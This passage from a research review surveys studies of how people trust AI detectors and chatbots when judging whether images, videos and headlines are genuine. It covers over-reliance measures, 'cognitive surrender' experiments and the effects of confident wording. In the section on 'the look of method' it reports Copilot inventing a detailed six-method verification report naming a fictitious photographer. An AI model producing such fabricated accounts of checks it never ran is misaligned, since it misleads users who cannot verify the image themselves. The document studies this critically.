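**A reliable detector makes a rare mistake.** A picture editor uses the detector from the earlier worked example, and half of the images she checks are fakes. The detector flags a genuine photograph as fake. She becomes about 95% sure that it is fake and leaves it out, so the photographer loses a sale. She has not over-trusted the detector, because about one in twenty of its "fake" verdicts will be wrong in her work, and she allowed for that. If she had been certain, she would have over-trusted this verdict, and she would over-trust the correct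 "fake" verdicts just as much by being certain of them.

A person can trust a detector too much even when its verdict is correct. For example, a man uploads an AI-generated picture to PGC, a detector that flagged real photographs almost as often as fakes in the test by Yu and colleagues. PGC flags the picture, and he becomes convinced that it is fake. He is right, but the flag should have raised his estimate of the chance that it was fake only from 50% to 52%. Since nothing went wrong, he may trust PGC even more next time.

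Zhou and colleagues asked 400 participants to judge 32 faces with each of two fictitious detectors, one described as wrongly flagging 30% of real images and the other as wrongly flagging 3%. The researchers attached a "synthetic" label to half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones, so each verdict had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gave no evidence either way. Participants who believed the 3% description had more confidence in the verdicts than was warranted, through no fault of their own. This still counts as over-trust, which is a mismatch between a person's confidence and what the verdict warrants, whether or not the person was careless.

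**A person cannot check a verdict and knows it.** A woman sees a portrait with no earlier copies online and doubts that she can judge it by eye. She may well be right. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found that 165 people averaged 54% on a set of difficult images, slightly better than guessing. A tool's warning may not help her see the problem either. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that warning labels on videos did not enable people to look closer and spot the irregularities, so accepting a warning may depend on trusting whoever issued it.

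Someone who cannot check an image herself may ask a chatbot and go by its answer. Having no other way to check does not make the chatbot more reliable. She can rely on it completely without over-trusting it if she concludes "probably real, but I couldn't check". She over-trusts it if she treats the matter as settled because she cannot check. She could also leave the question open, but the chatbot is unlikely to suggest that. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a test of AI-generated legal evidence, 136 people answered "unsure" in 5.4% of their 2,720 judgements, while AI models did so in 9 of 5,600 (0.16%).

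**A person follows only the verdicts that suit him.** A partisan shares Grok's verdict when it embarrasses the other side, but calls Grok worthless when it embarrasses his own. Because he trusts the verdicts he likes too much and the rest too little, his average confidence in Grok may look about right. His reaction depends on which side the answer helps, which suggests that learning Grok's error rates would not change his behaviour much.

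The editor made an error without over-trust, and the man with PGC over-trusted without making an error. Counting people's mistakes therefore cannot measure over-trust.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Confidence in a verdict is harder to observe than behaviour, so researchers mostly record what people do with verdicts. Over-reliance is the share of wrong verdicts that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of correct verdicts that they do not follow.

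Someone who follows every verdict scores 100% on over-reliance and 0% on under-reliance, and someone who rejects every verdict scores the reverse. If a study reported only one measure, one of these people would look perfect, though neither tries to tell good verdicts from bad ones.

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong verdict means giving the right answer. The two measures then determine how often a person is right:

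*accuracy = share of verdicts that are correct × (1 − under-reliance) + share that are wrong × (1 − over-reliance)*

For a tool that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| What the user does | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right answers per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every verdict | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Rejects every verdict | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 50 |
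| Rejects half of the wrong verdicts and a tenth of the correct ones | 50% | 10% | 82 |
| Rejects half of the wrong verdicts and a quarter of the correct ones | 50% | 25% | 70 |

Second-guessing a good tool improves accuracy only for people who are quite good at spotting its errors. If the tool is right 95% of the time, a user who catches half of its errors but also rejects more than about 2.6% of its correct verdicts will be wrong more often than one who accepts every verdict. High over-reliance therefore does not always mean that someone is using a tool badly.

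It is also hard to say what counts as following a verdict, because a person who gives the same wrong answer as the tool may have given it anyway. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI fact-checking assistant on examples where the model was unsure. People without help were right on 61.5% of the examples that the model got wrong. If only two answers were possible, their wrong answers on the other 38.5% would match the model's and be counted as over-reliance, even though they had not seen its verdicts.

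One way to measure over-trust is to compare people who see the verdict with people who don't. Another is to count only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) does this and reports that people adopted correct contrary advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong contrary advice 80% of the time. Among the studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), some measure acceptance of a wrong prediction, some disagreement with the AI, and some willingness to share a false story, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

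### What people did with right and wrong verdicts

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021), Groh, Epstein and colleagues showed people ten-second videos of unknown actors. Half the videos were deepfakes. After each video, participants moved a slider to show how sure they were that it was fake or real. They then saw the probability given by the winning model from a major detection contest, and could move the slider again.

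The 304 recruited participants identified 66% of the videos correctly before seeing the model's prediction and 73% afterwards. The model was right on 80% of the same 50 videos, so participants would have done better by following it every time. They revised their confidence in only 24% of trials and changed their answer in 12%. On these videos, under-reliance reduced their accuracy more than over-reliance. But the model had scored only 65% on the contest's full set of 4,000 videos, and on a sample like that, following it every time would probably not have improved their accuracy.

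Seeing the model's predictions made participants an average of 10.4% more accurate on the 40 videos it classified correctly, but 2.7% less accurate on the 10 where it was wrong or undecided. The worst case was an additional deepfake of Kim Jong-un, which the model gave a 2% chance of being fake. The share of people who correctly identified the video as fake fell from 56% to 34% after they saw this number.

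Over-reliance in that result is either up to 66% or about 40%, depending on the measure. After seeing the prediction, 66% of people failed to identify the fake, but 44% had already failed without help. The net increase of 22 points equals about 40% of the 56% who were right at first.

The participants arguably had better evidence than the model, because they could consider whether Kim would speak English or say such a thing. Groh and colleagues suspect that the model failed because it was trained on face swaps, while this video had altered lip movements. The model's good record on face swaps was little reason to trust it on this video, but nobody had told the participants that.

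Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, ran a similar experiment with still images at the University of Amsterdam. They showed 292 people in the United Kingdom ten images, each for ten seconds. The images had circulated as disinformation or resembled ones that had. Participants said whether each image was AI-generated and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the verdict of a commercial detector, Hive Moderation, with a reminder that such tools are not 100% accurate. After seeing the verdict, they could change their answer.

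People changed their answers roughly as a sensible person using a decent tool would. They did so for 34% of the less realistic images and 41% of the more realistic ones, and were more likely to do so when they had been less sure. Each step down in confidence raised the odds of a change by about 22%, so someone who rated their confidence 1 had more than three times the odds of someone who rated it 7.

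Farooq and de Vreese chose a detector that was right about every image in the study, so participants had no wrong verdicts to follow and the experiment could not detect over-reliance. It also doesn't give a clean figure for under-reliance, because the published averages combine people who were wrong at first with people who were already right and had no reason to change.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used a tool that often failed. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political news headlines with pictures, half of them true, and asked whether they believed each one or would share it. Participants saw either no fact check, one written by people, or one from ChatGPT 3.5, then the current version. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines,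 it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

Human fact checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's fact checks did not change it significantly. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 points compared with people who saw no fact check. Belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT's verdict was uncertain.

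Both shifts in belief went the wrong way, but they do not clearly show over-trust. ChatGPT called false headlines "false" 4.5 times as often as true ones, so a calibrated reader would have lowered her belief whenever she saw that verdict, including the four times it was wrong. It answered "unsure" 6.5 times as often for true headlines as for false ones, so a reader who knew this would have been right to raise her belief. But participants could hardly have known it, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise in belief for the 13 true headlines that got the same answer. Some people probably took a hesitant reply as mild support. Neither measure of reliance captures that mistake, because people cannot follow "unsure" as a verdict.

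### Wrongly rejected accusations

People can also trust a good tool too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read short written accounts of events such as car accidents and hospital stays, some of which were lies. Each account came with a score from a supposed lie-detection AI, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful. The AI was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others. Participants then scored each account on the same scale.

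When the AI judged an account deceptive, people's scores were on average 19.4 points (out of 100) closer to "truthful" than the AI's, but they were only 5.3 points closer to "deceptive" when it judged an account truthful. People's scores differed more from the AI's deceptive verdicts when the AI was more confident in them.

Part of that last result may come from the scale. A person who always gives a cautious score near the middle will differ more from an extreme AI score than from a moderate one, even if she never rejects the AI's judgment. Comparing the order of the scores avoids most of this problem. The 89% accurate AI ranked a random true account above a random lie 90% of the time, but people who could see its scores did so 76% of the time, which means they left much of its useful information unused.

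Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to follow its verdicts less. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation can do social harm. That reluctance may be weaker for a picture from an anonymous account, but calling a bystander's photograph AI-generated also accuses the bystander.

People can adjust their trust in a tool when they know how accurate it is. In another lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants who learned the AI's accuracy relied on it less when it was poor, and so avoided losses. Users who ask a chatbot about an image rarely have an accuracy figure for it.

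### People who ask because they have no view

In the experiments on videos and still images described above, participants committed to an answer before they saw the tool's, so they had an answer to defend. In the study by Groh and colleagues, participants spent a median of 22 seconds on their first answer and 3 seconds deciding whether to change it. Someone who types "is this real?" under a post may not have settled on an answer first.

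Some of the usual measures of reliance are hard to apply when people give no answer of their own before seeing the AI's verdict. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found that students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students when trying to spot AI-written news. One of their measures, the weight of advice, is how far a person moves from her first answer towards the advice, so it can't be calculated without a first answer.

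People with no view may follow verdicts more often, because low confidence predicted deference in the Amsterdam study and they presumably have less confidence than anyone in it. Choosing to ask for a verdict may also matter. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to see an AI's lie-detection verdicts were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw them automatically. DeVerna and colleagues also let some participants choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact check. For false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, belief was 29 points higher among those who opened it. Simply following the verdict would have lowered their belief, and because participants chose for themselves, the difference may reflect the kind of people who open fact checks more than the effect of the checks.

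*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) found that people judging possible deepfakes performed equally well whether they received advice while deciding or after a first evaluation. This is some evidence that making a first judgement without advice matters less than one might think. But the two groups could still have relied on the advice to different degrees, because people who follow more of both the right and the wrong verdicts may end up with the same score. Everyone in the experiment had also agreed to judge videos, so the result may not apply to people who want someone else to judge for them.

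People with no firm view can also lean one way. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked people which way they lean when they cannot decide whether an image is real. In a group that had judged everyday scenes, 70% said AI-generated, as did 89% in a group that had judged more unusual scenes. Such people may readily accept a wrong "fake" verdict and resist a correct "authentic" one, so a single over-reliance figure would describe them badly.

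Experiments may also make people more watchful than they are when scrolling. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) found that people who did not know they were looking for deepfakes identified 51% of videos correctly, while Groh and colleagues found 66% among people who knew. A user who asks a chatbot about a picture is probably between these two groups in watchfulness, since something about the picture made her ask.

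The experiments in which people judge the image first probably understate how often people who ask an AI will follow a wrong verdict, and overstate how often they will reject a correct one. The size of these errors can't be estimated from these studies. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), which tested unaided viewers, lists reliance on detector outputs among the things that controlled experiments still have to establish. A direct test would recruit people with a real question about an image and give some a wrong verdict, some a correct one and some none, without asking for their own judgement first. It would also need to ask how sure they were afterwards, because a person with no view who follows a wrong verdict, but thinks there is a 30% chance that it is wrong, may have judged the tool's reliability correctly.

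## Why people stop checking after the AI has answered

In most of the experiments described so far, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which many people who ask a chatbot about an image don't do. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) came closer to everyday use by letting people choose whether to consult a chatbot, and they could do so before thinking about the question. The questions were reasoning puzzles, so the results may not fully apply to images. But the researchers secretly controlled when the chatbot was wrong, so they could measure what people do with a wrong answer they asked for.

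### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments on cognitive surrender with 1,372 participants in all, and registered their predictions beforehand. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

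A chatbot built on GPT-4o appeared next to the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation in both cases. Participants could consult it as much as they liked, ignore it or overrule it.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

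The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. A fairer measure is the drop in puzzles solved, from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it was wrong. That drop includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If all of it came from the 53% of puzzles on which they did open it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points. Assuming that the people who opened the chatbot were as good at puzzles as everyone else, its wrong answers would then have misled roughly six in ten of those who would otherwise have been right.

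People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made everyone less accurate, but they did not open the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit). Shaw and Nave found more surrender under time pressure when they pooled all three experiments, though the estimate was very imprecise. Much of the change came from people who rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one.

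In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also accepted slightly more of its correct ones. So they had become better at telling the two apart, rather than more suspicious in general. The share of puzzles solved was:

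| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even with payment and feedback, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than they did alone. The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Participants now rated their confidence after each puzzle, and it was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

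Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

A puzzle solver can test the chatbot's answer with a little arithmetic. Someone looking at a portrait often has no comparable test, and people in Pavão's experiment did little better than guessing. Surrender in the full sense means giving up a judgement someone could have made, so the word describes many of these users poorly. They may well follow wrong verdicts more often than the puzzle solvers did, because nothing they can see contradicts the verdict, but that would be less of a lapse on their part.

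People who ask about an image also rarely find out later whether the verdict was right, so they don't get the feedback that may have helped in the third experiment. But a wrong verdict about an image may be easier to notice if it conflicts with who posted the image or with other reports, while the chatbot's wrong answers to the puzzles were chosen to be tempting. The percentages therefore can't be applied to images. Still, being able to check is probably not enough for images either, since most of the puzzle solvers who opened the chatbot could have caught at least some of its errors with a minute's thought and didn't.

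The experiments leave open why people stop. There are six plausible causes, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a user thinks a photograph is as likely to be fake as real. Ten minutes of searching could settle the question. Grok answers within about a minute, and she now thinks there is a one in ten chance that its answer is wrong. The search would still take ten minutes, but she expects to gain much less from it. On this account, people stop checking because the answer has made further checking seem not worth the time, and they may do so without trusting the tool very much.

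Little research directly measures how much effort it takes to check an image. *MAD-Sherlock* (2024), which presents an AI system that judges whether a picture fits its caption, asked 30 volunteers to assess ten captioned pictures, first alone and then with the system's analysis. They took under 13 minutes on average for all ten. The paper projects that this would take 30 to 45 minutes without AI, but no one was timed doing it.

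People's own accounts fit the explanation reasonably well. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said that they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% that they do so selectively, and 11% that they never do. Those who verify selectively said they considered how much was at stake. Probably fewer than 38% always verify in practice, given how rarely the puzzle solvers overruled a wrong answer. People may be reluctant to admit that they don't check.

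If people stopped checking mainly because it takes time and effort, they should rely on the AI more when time is scarcer. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit increased reliance only slightly, if at all, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. However, participants scrutinised the answers more when they received feedback and were paid for being right, which supports the explanation. Time and effort also can't easily explain why someone would skip a reverse image search of a widely published press photograph, which takes seconds, unless she doesn't know the option exists.

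### Confident wording

People judge how likely an answer is to be right by how it sounds. This works with a speaker who says "I think" when unsure, but not with a language model whose wording is only loosely related to its accuracy.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer thousands of exam questions in five languages, each answer including a phrase that expressed some degree of certainty. When GPT-4o, the best of the three, used a strongly confident phrase, it was wrong 15% of the time on average, and 11% in English. The smallest model was wrong about half the time when it sounded certain.

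They then recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages, and showed them difficult geography questions. Below each question was only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on strongly confident replies 65% of the time on average, including 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

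Multiplying the two rates gives a rough chance that a confidently worded reply is both wrong and believed, which for GPT-4o was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, which ought to have protected people, but the same participants gave Japanese hedges less weight than English ones.

People relied even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones. The absence of expressed doubt may therefore matter more than a show of certainty, and "This photo is real" is a plain statement of this kind. The task also resembles image checking because Rathi and colleagues picked questions so hard that few participants could rely on their own knowledge, and participants had to choose whether to stop or to check.

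However, chatbots do not always sound sure about images. In the Tow Center test published by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, chatbots that correctly identified a photograph as real often added "likely" or "appears to be". Readers who take these hedges seriously will doubt some correct verdicts, but they would miss any warning the hedges carry if they ignored them.

Some evidence also suggests that people's trust in an AI's answer doesn't depend only on its tone. In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people seemed to resist the AI's accusations most when it was most confident. A study of political headlines, described below, found that even an openly inconclusive answer can change people's minds.

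### The look of method

When an AI tool describes how it reached an answer, the answer seems to have been checked already. The most extreme example in the Tow Center test is Copilot's invented report on the earthquake photograph from Myanmar. Copilot claimed to have used six methods, including camera data, image searches, copyright records, a watermark test and an analysis of the sun's position. It also named a real tool, made by the investigative group Bellingcat, for working out locations from shadows. According to the report, all this confirmed that a man named John Smith had taken the photograph in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

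Agreement among six methods would be strong evidence, so a reader who mistakenly believes the chatbot's description of them has a good reason to stop checking. Moscow's Saint Basil's Cathedral makes this report easy to reject, but the same list of methods would be much harder to doubt if the chatbot had named a plausible city. The Tow Center's researchers already knew the right answer, so their test shows that chatbots produce such reports but doesn't show that people believe them.

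*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides better evidence of belief. Participants in the experiment judged whether an AI's answers were correct. They accepted more answers, including more wrong ones, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation generated afterwards. False trust, measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer and lowest when it gave points on both sides. The amount of explanation can't be the whole cause, because an explanation that included objections made people more discerning. The experiment had only 25 people per condition, and the task did not involve images.

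A list of sources can have a similar effect by changing what people count as checking. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, in *Who says that's true?*, followed 30 people of varied educational backgrounds as they used both Google and a chatbot to resolve everyday questions about science, health and food. With the chatbot, many stopped opening and comparing several sources. Instead, they checked whether the chatbot had accurately represented the sources it cited, or settled for a familiar website name. Everyone held a conversation with the chatbot, but almost no one challenged it or asked why it had picked those sources.

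Users who open the sources a chatbot cites can catch a misquoted article, but they can't tell from those sources whether the chatbot left out the article that mattered. With images, a user might click through to a genuine report of an explosion and conclude that a picture of it is authentic, even though the report never showed that picture.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of how people check articles that rely on data, participants also trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning. Ten of them took visual evidence as a sign that they could stop checking. However, they often disregarded charts that the tool had drawn badly, while accepting its written conclusions.

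The main reason to doubt that the look of method matters much on X is that most of Grok's fact checks in the sample by Wack and Warren named no source and gave no link. If people accept these as readily as fact checks with a source or link, the look of method can't be what persuades them. Nobody has compared how readily people accept the two kinds.

### The belief that a machine is neutral or knows its own kind

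People may treat an AI's verdict as final because they believe that a machine is impartial, or that an AI must be good at recognising what other AIs have made.

Researchers call the first belief the machine heuristic, a tendency to see AI as objective and accurate. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, suggest, but did not test, that it is one reason people in their experiments accepted fact checks from chatbots whose politics they did not share. They cite earlier work by Horne in which, among people who distrusted news organisations, warning labels attributed to AI reduced trust in false headlines more than labels from other sources did. Bobek and colleagues cite a weaker finding, that knowing an AI wrote a fact check does not necessarily make it less persuasive. This doesn't show that AI authorship makes a fact check more persuasive.

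The second belief seems untested. It is partly true of a chatbot with a watermark reader, such as Gemini, which may make the belief more misleading about the rest. Anku Rani of the MIT Media Lab, quoted in Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, thinks users get excited about "magical" language models and forget that they are statistical. This is a researcher's impression rather than a measurement, though it may well be right.

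The best evidence against the idea that people have a general faith in machines comes from research on images. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants judged whether faces were synthetic with help from an AI that was right 90% of the time. The researchers truthfully told them how accurate the AI was, but participants were right only 65% of the time. Anyone who believed that the AI had special access to the answer would have followed it and scored 90%.

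The same experiment found that reputation has some effect. Participants agreed somewhat more with a 60% accurate AI when the researchers falsely described it as 90% accurate. But they agreed more with the 90% accurate AI even when told it was right only 60% of the time, so they were judging its answers as well as its description. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who have since used chatbots for years may treat them differently.

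### Agreement with what one already thinks

A person who already suspects that a picture is fake may stop checking as soon as a tool labels it fake, and keep looking if the tool labels it real. Wack and Warren found in spot checks that some people who tag Grok seem to have no sincere doubt and only want to mock the person who posted. Such users are unlikely to check an answer that suits them.

He and colleagues tested the political form of this explanation in two experiments with 705 Americans. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot on GPT-5.1, each of which searched outlets on its own side and answered from that perspective. Participants saw eight political headlines, each with a picture. They rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot that had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and then rated it again. Participants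 used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

Correct verdicts from the chatbot raised trust in true headlines by about one point and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8, largely regardless of whether participants thought the chatbot shared their political views. However, trust in a true headline rose less when both the headline and the chatbot seemed far from the participant's own politics. For false headlines, the perceived political distance between participant and chatbot had no significant effect.

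Wrong verdicts also changed people's trust in headlines, lowering it more than they raised it. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 points in the first experiment and 1.02 in the second. When it called a false headline true, trust rose by only 0.45 and 0.27. Part of the gap may be because trust in true headlines started higher and had further to fall, but the gap still suggests that wrongly dismissing something genuine can do more damage than wrongly endorsing a fake. A verdict of "unverifiable" also mostly lowered trust. For true headlines, trust fell by 0.63 points in the first experiment but rose slightly in the second.

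These results weaken the political explanation but don't rule it out. When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives the right-leaning one. Political agreement may therefore have much of its effect when people choose which tool to ask, before they see an answer. The experiments also measured trust after one required exchange, so they can't show whether people would keep checking an unwelcome answer at home.

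In *PITCH* (2024), which tested people on faked voices in phone calls, listeners became more confident when the machine's verdict matched their first guess and less confident when it didn't, whether or not the verdict was correct. This may have been reasonable, because the listeners had heard that the machine was 87.7% accurate, and agreement from such a machine is a good reason to be more confident. It would be a mistake only if their confidence rose too far.

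*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* found that most undecided people reported leaning towards "AI-generated". For images without a political side, that leaning may be the relevant prior view. If so, people would stop checking sooner after a "fake" verdict than after a "real" one.

### Loss of practice

People who rely on a chatbot to do their checking may gradually become worse at it, and so have less reason to try. In an MIT Media Lab study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 67 people over four weeks. They used news headlines paired with pictures, half of them real and half AI-generated.

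Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged four pairs alone, then discussed the same four with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged them again. Finally, they judged new pairs alone. The chatbot tried to persuade anyone who was wrong. Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher after the discussions than before. On the new pairs, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

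Other figures in the study suggest that this drop may not reflect a loss of skill. On the pairs that people judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. If people had lost a skill, they should have lacked it at the start of a session too. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence or tiredness after the discussions explains at least part of the larger drop. The study had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, so it can't show how much people would have declined through boredom alone.

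The decline came almost entirely from fabricated items, which people increasingly accepted as real. Their accuracy on real news was stable.

An earlier experiment by the same group gives less cause for worry. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) found that 80 people's accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with a chatbot's help. It returned to 60% on new items without the chatbot, so the help had neither improved nor worsened their unaided judgment.

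People may also have little skill to lose in judging images by eye. Pavão's participants improved only slightly with repeated attempts. Looking for earlier copies, comparing reports and asking who took the picture are probably more important skills. Neither MIT study measured whether people got worse at these or did them less.

In the four-week study, people who were wrong at first changed their answer in 81% of their conversations with the chatbot, while those who were right kept theirs in 99%. But the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so following it was always correct. The figures therefore can't show what people would have done with a wrong verdict.

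### Which causes have evidence from images

Some of the clearest evidence that people read too much into an answer about an image comes from AI labels. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people judged claims with pictures, some of which were labelled as AI-made. The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. People let information about a picture's origin influence their view of the claim, even though it couldn't establish whether the claim was true. The experiment did not identify why they did this.

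Of the six causes, only loss of practice has been studied using AI-generated news pictures, and the results support a temporary drop in performance better than a lost skill. The headlines in He and colleagues' study came with pictures, but the chatbots checked only the headlines, so the evidence on political agreement concerns text claims. The evidence on agreement with a first guess comes from audio. General faith in machines has been tested on synthetic faces, and the results mostly count against it as a cause. The idea that AI can recognize AI-made content has not been tested.

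The evidence on the AI's wording comes from trivia questions, and the evidence on its explanations comes from other questions put to language models. Both probably apply to images, because a person who can't judge the picture has little except the AI's answer to go on. The time and effort needed to check is the most obvious reason people stop, and may be the most common, but for images the evidence is a projected time saving and what people say about themselves.

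## When it is reasonable to let an AI tool settle the question

Nobody can check everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking further may therefore be relying on it as she sensibly relies on her doctor and her mechanic. Whether that is sensible here depends on whether the tool deserves to be a final authority, meaning a source whose answer ends the inquiry.

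### Relying on people who know better

On Hardwig's account, a patient has good reasons to believe a diagnosis if she has good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for it. Her reasons support the belief that the doctor has made the necessary inquiry and knows what she is talking about, but they don't strengthen the medical case for the diagnosis.

Hardwig concluded from this that "the final court of rational appeal" belongs to the expert, because a layperson can raise objections but only the expert can judge whether they are good. In his view, a patient who reads up a little and then diagnoses herself is less rational than one who defers. But he allowed a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He also thought she should suspend belief, where she can, if the best experts disagree.

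This account fits AI tools badly in two ways. The patient needs good reason to think the doctor has made an inquiry, but a chatbot's user often can't tell whether the chatbot has made one. Copilot's invented report on the Myanmar earthquake photograph, for example, described an inquiry in great detail. Hardwig also assumed that a layperson who picks a lesser expert by mistake will still get a better opinion than her own. That is probably true of cardiologists, but not of detectors. A user who chose the detector PGC, for example, would learn almost nothing from its verdict.

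### What recordings used to settle

For most of the last century, a recording often settled an argument. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) describes two ways recordings kept people honest. One was by correcting false statements. President Nixon denied for months that he knew of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the investigation. He resigned within weeks of handing over the tape.

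Recordings also made people more careful in advance, because anyone speaking about a public event knew that a recording might turn up. Rini thinks this effect is the more important one. In 2017 President Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just dismissed. No tapes appeared, but the hint led many observers to believe Comey more, since he had good reason to speak as though they existed.

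Recordings could do this because people treated them as almost the same as seeing for oneself. Rini once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple that didn't match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that she was right and that the painter had moved things around for a better composition. A painting is only as trustworthy as the person who made it, and she fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to the same level. A politician could then dismiss a genuine tape, and the public would have nothing further to consult. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," she told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she wasn't sure there was another ledge below.

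Rini suggests that Photoshop had already eroded this standing for still photographs, and that people coped by asking for video. For example, when a 2019 photograph seemed to show Joe Biden biting his wife's finger, a journalist looked for footage of the same moment. Video generators have since made this check less reliable, and many people now ask a chatbot instead.

Rini did not expect detection tools to restore what recordings had provided. Forgers can adapt to a detector, and corrections rarely reach or convince as many people as the fakes do. Both sides of a dispute could listen to the Nixon tape, but they have to take a detector's verdict on trust, and either side can look for another detector that disagrees.

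Recordings never settled as much as people thought, and a case that Rini retells shows why a better detector would not have helped. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle published an article vouching for photographs of fairies taken by two girls in Yorkshire. Technicians at Kodak had inspected the negatives and found no signs of faking, but refused to certify them as authentic. Conan Doyle considered whether the girls had posed cardboard drawings but dismissed the idea, partly because one of them was said to be frank by nature and had drawn unconvincing fairies when an investigator tested her. Sixty years later, the women admitted that they had photographed cardboard drawings.

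They had faked the scene rather than the photograph. In this report's terms, the image was authentic and its caption was false, so a perfect detector would also have passed it. The technicians answered the question about the negatives and refused to go further, whereas most chatbots are less careful to limit their answers.

### Thermometers and witnesses

People have different grounds for relying on instruments and on speakers. A parent who reads 39°C on a thermometer believes her child has a fever because the reading depends on the temperature and earlier readings have been right. The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that people can trust their senses without first establishing that those senses work, but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument. They usually build up that basis by using the instrument. He thought testimony also depends on this kind of knowledge, because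 a listener can learn what a speaker thinks only through language, which is itself an instrument.

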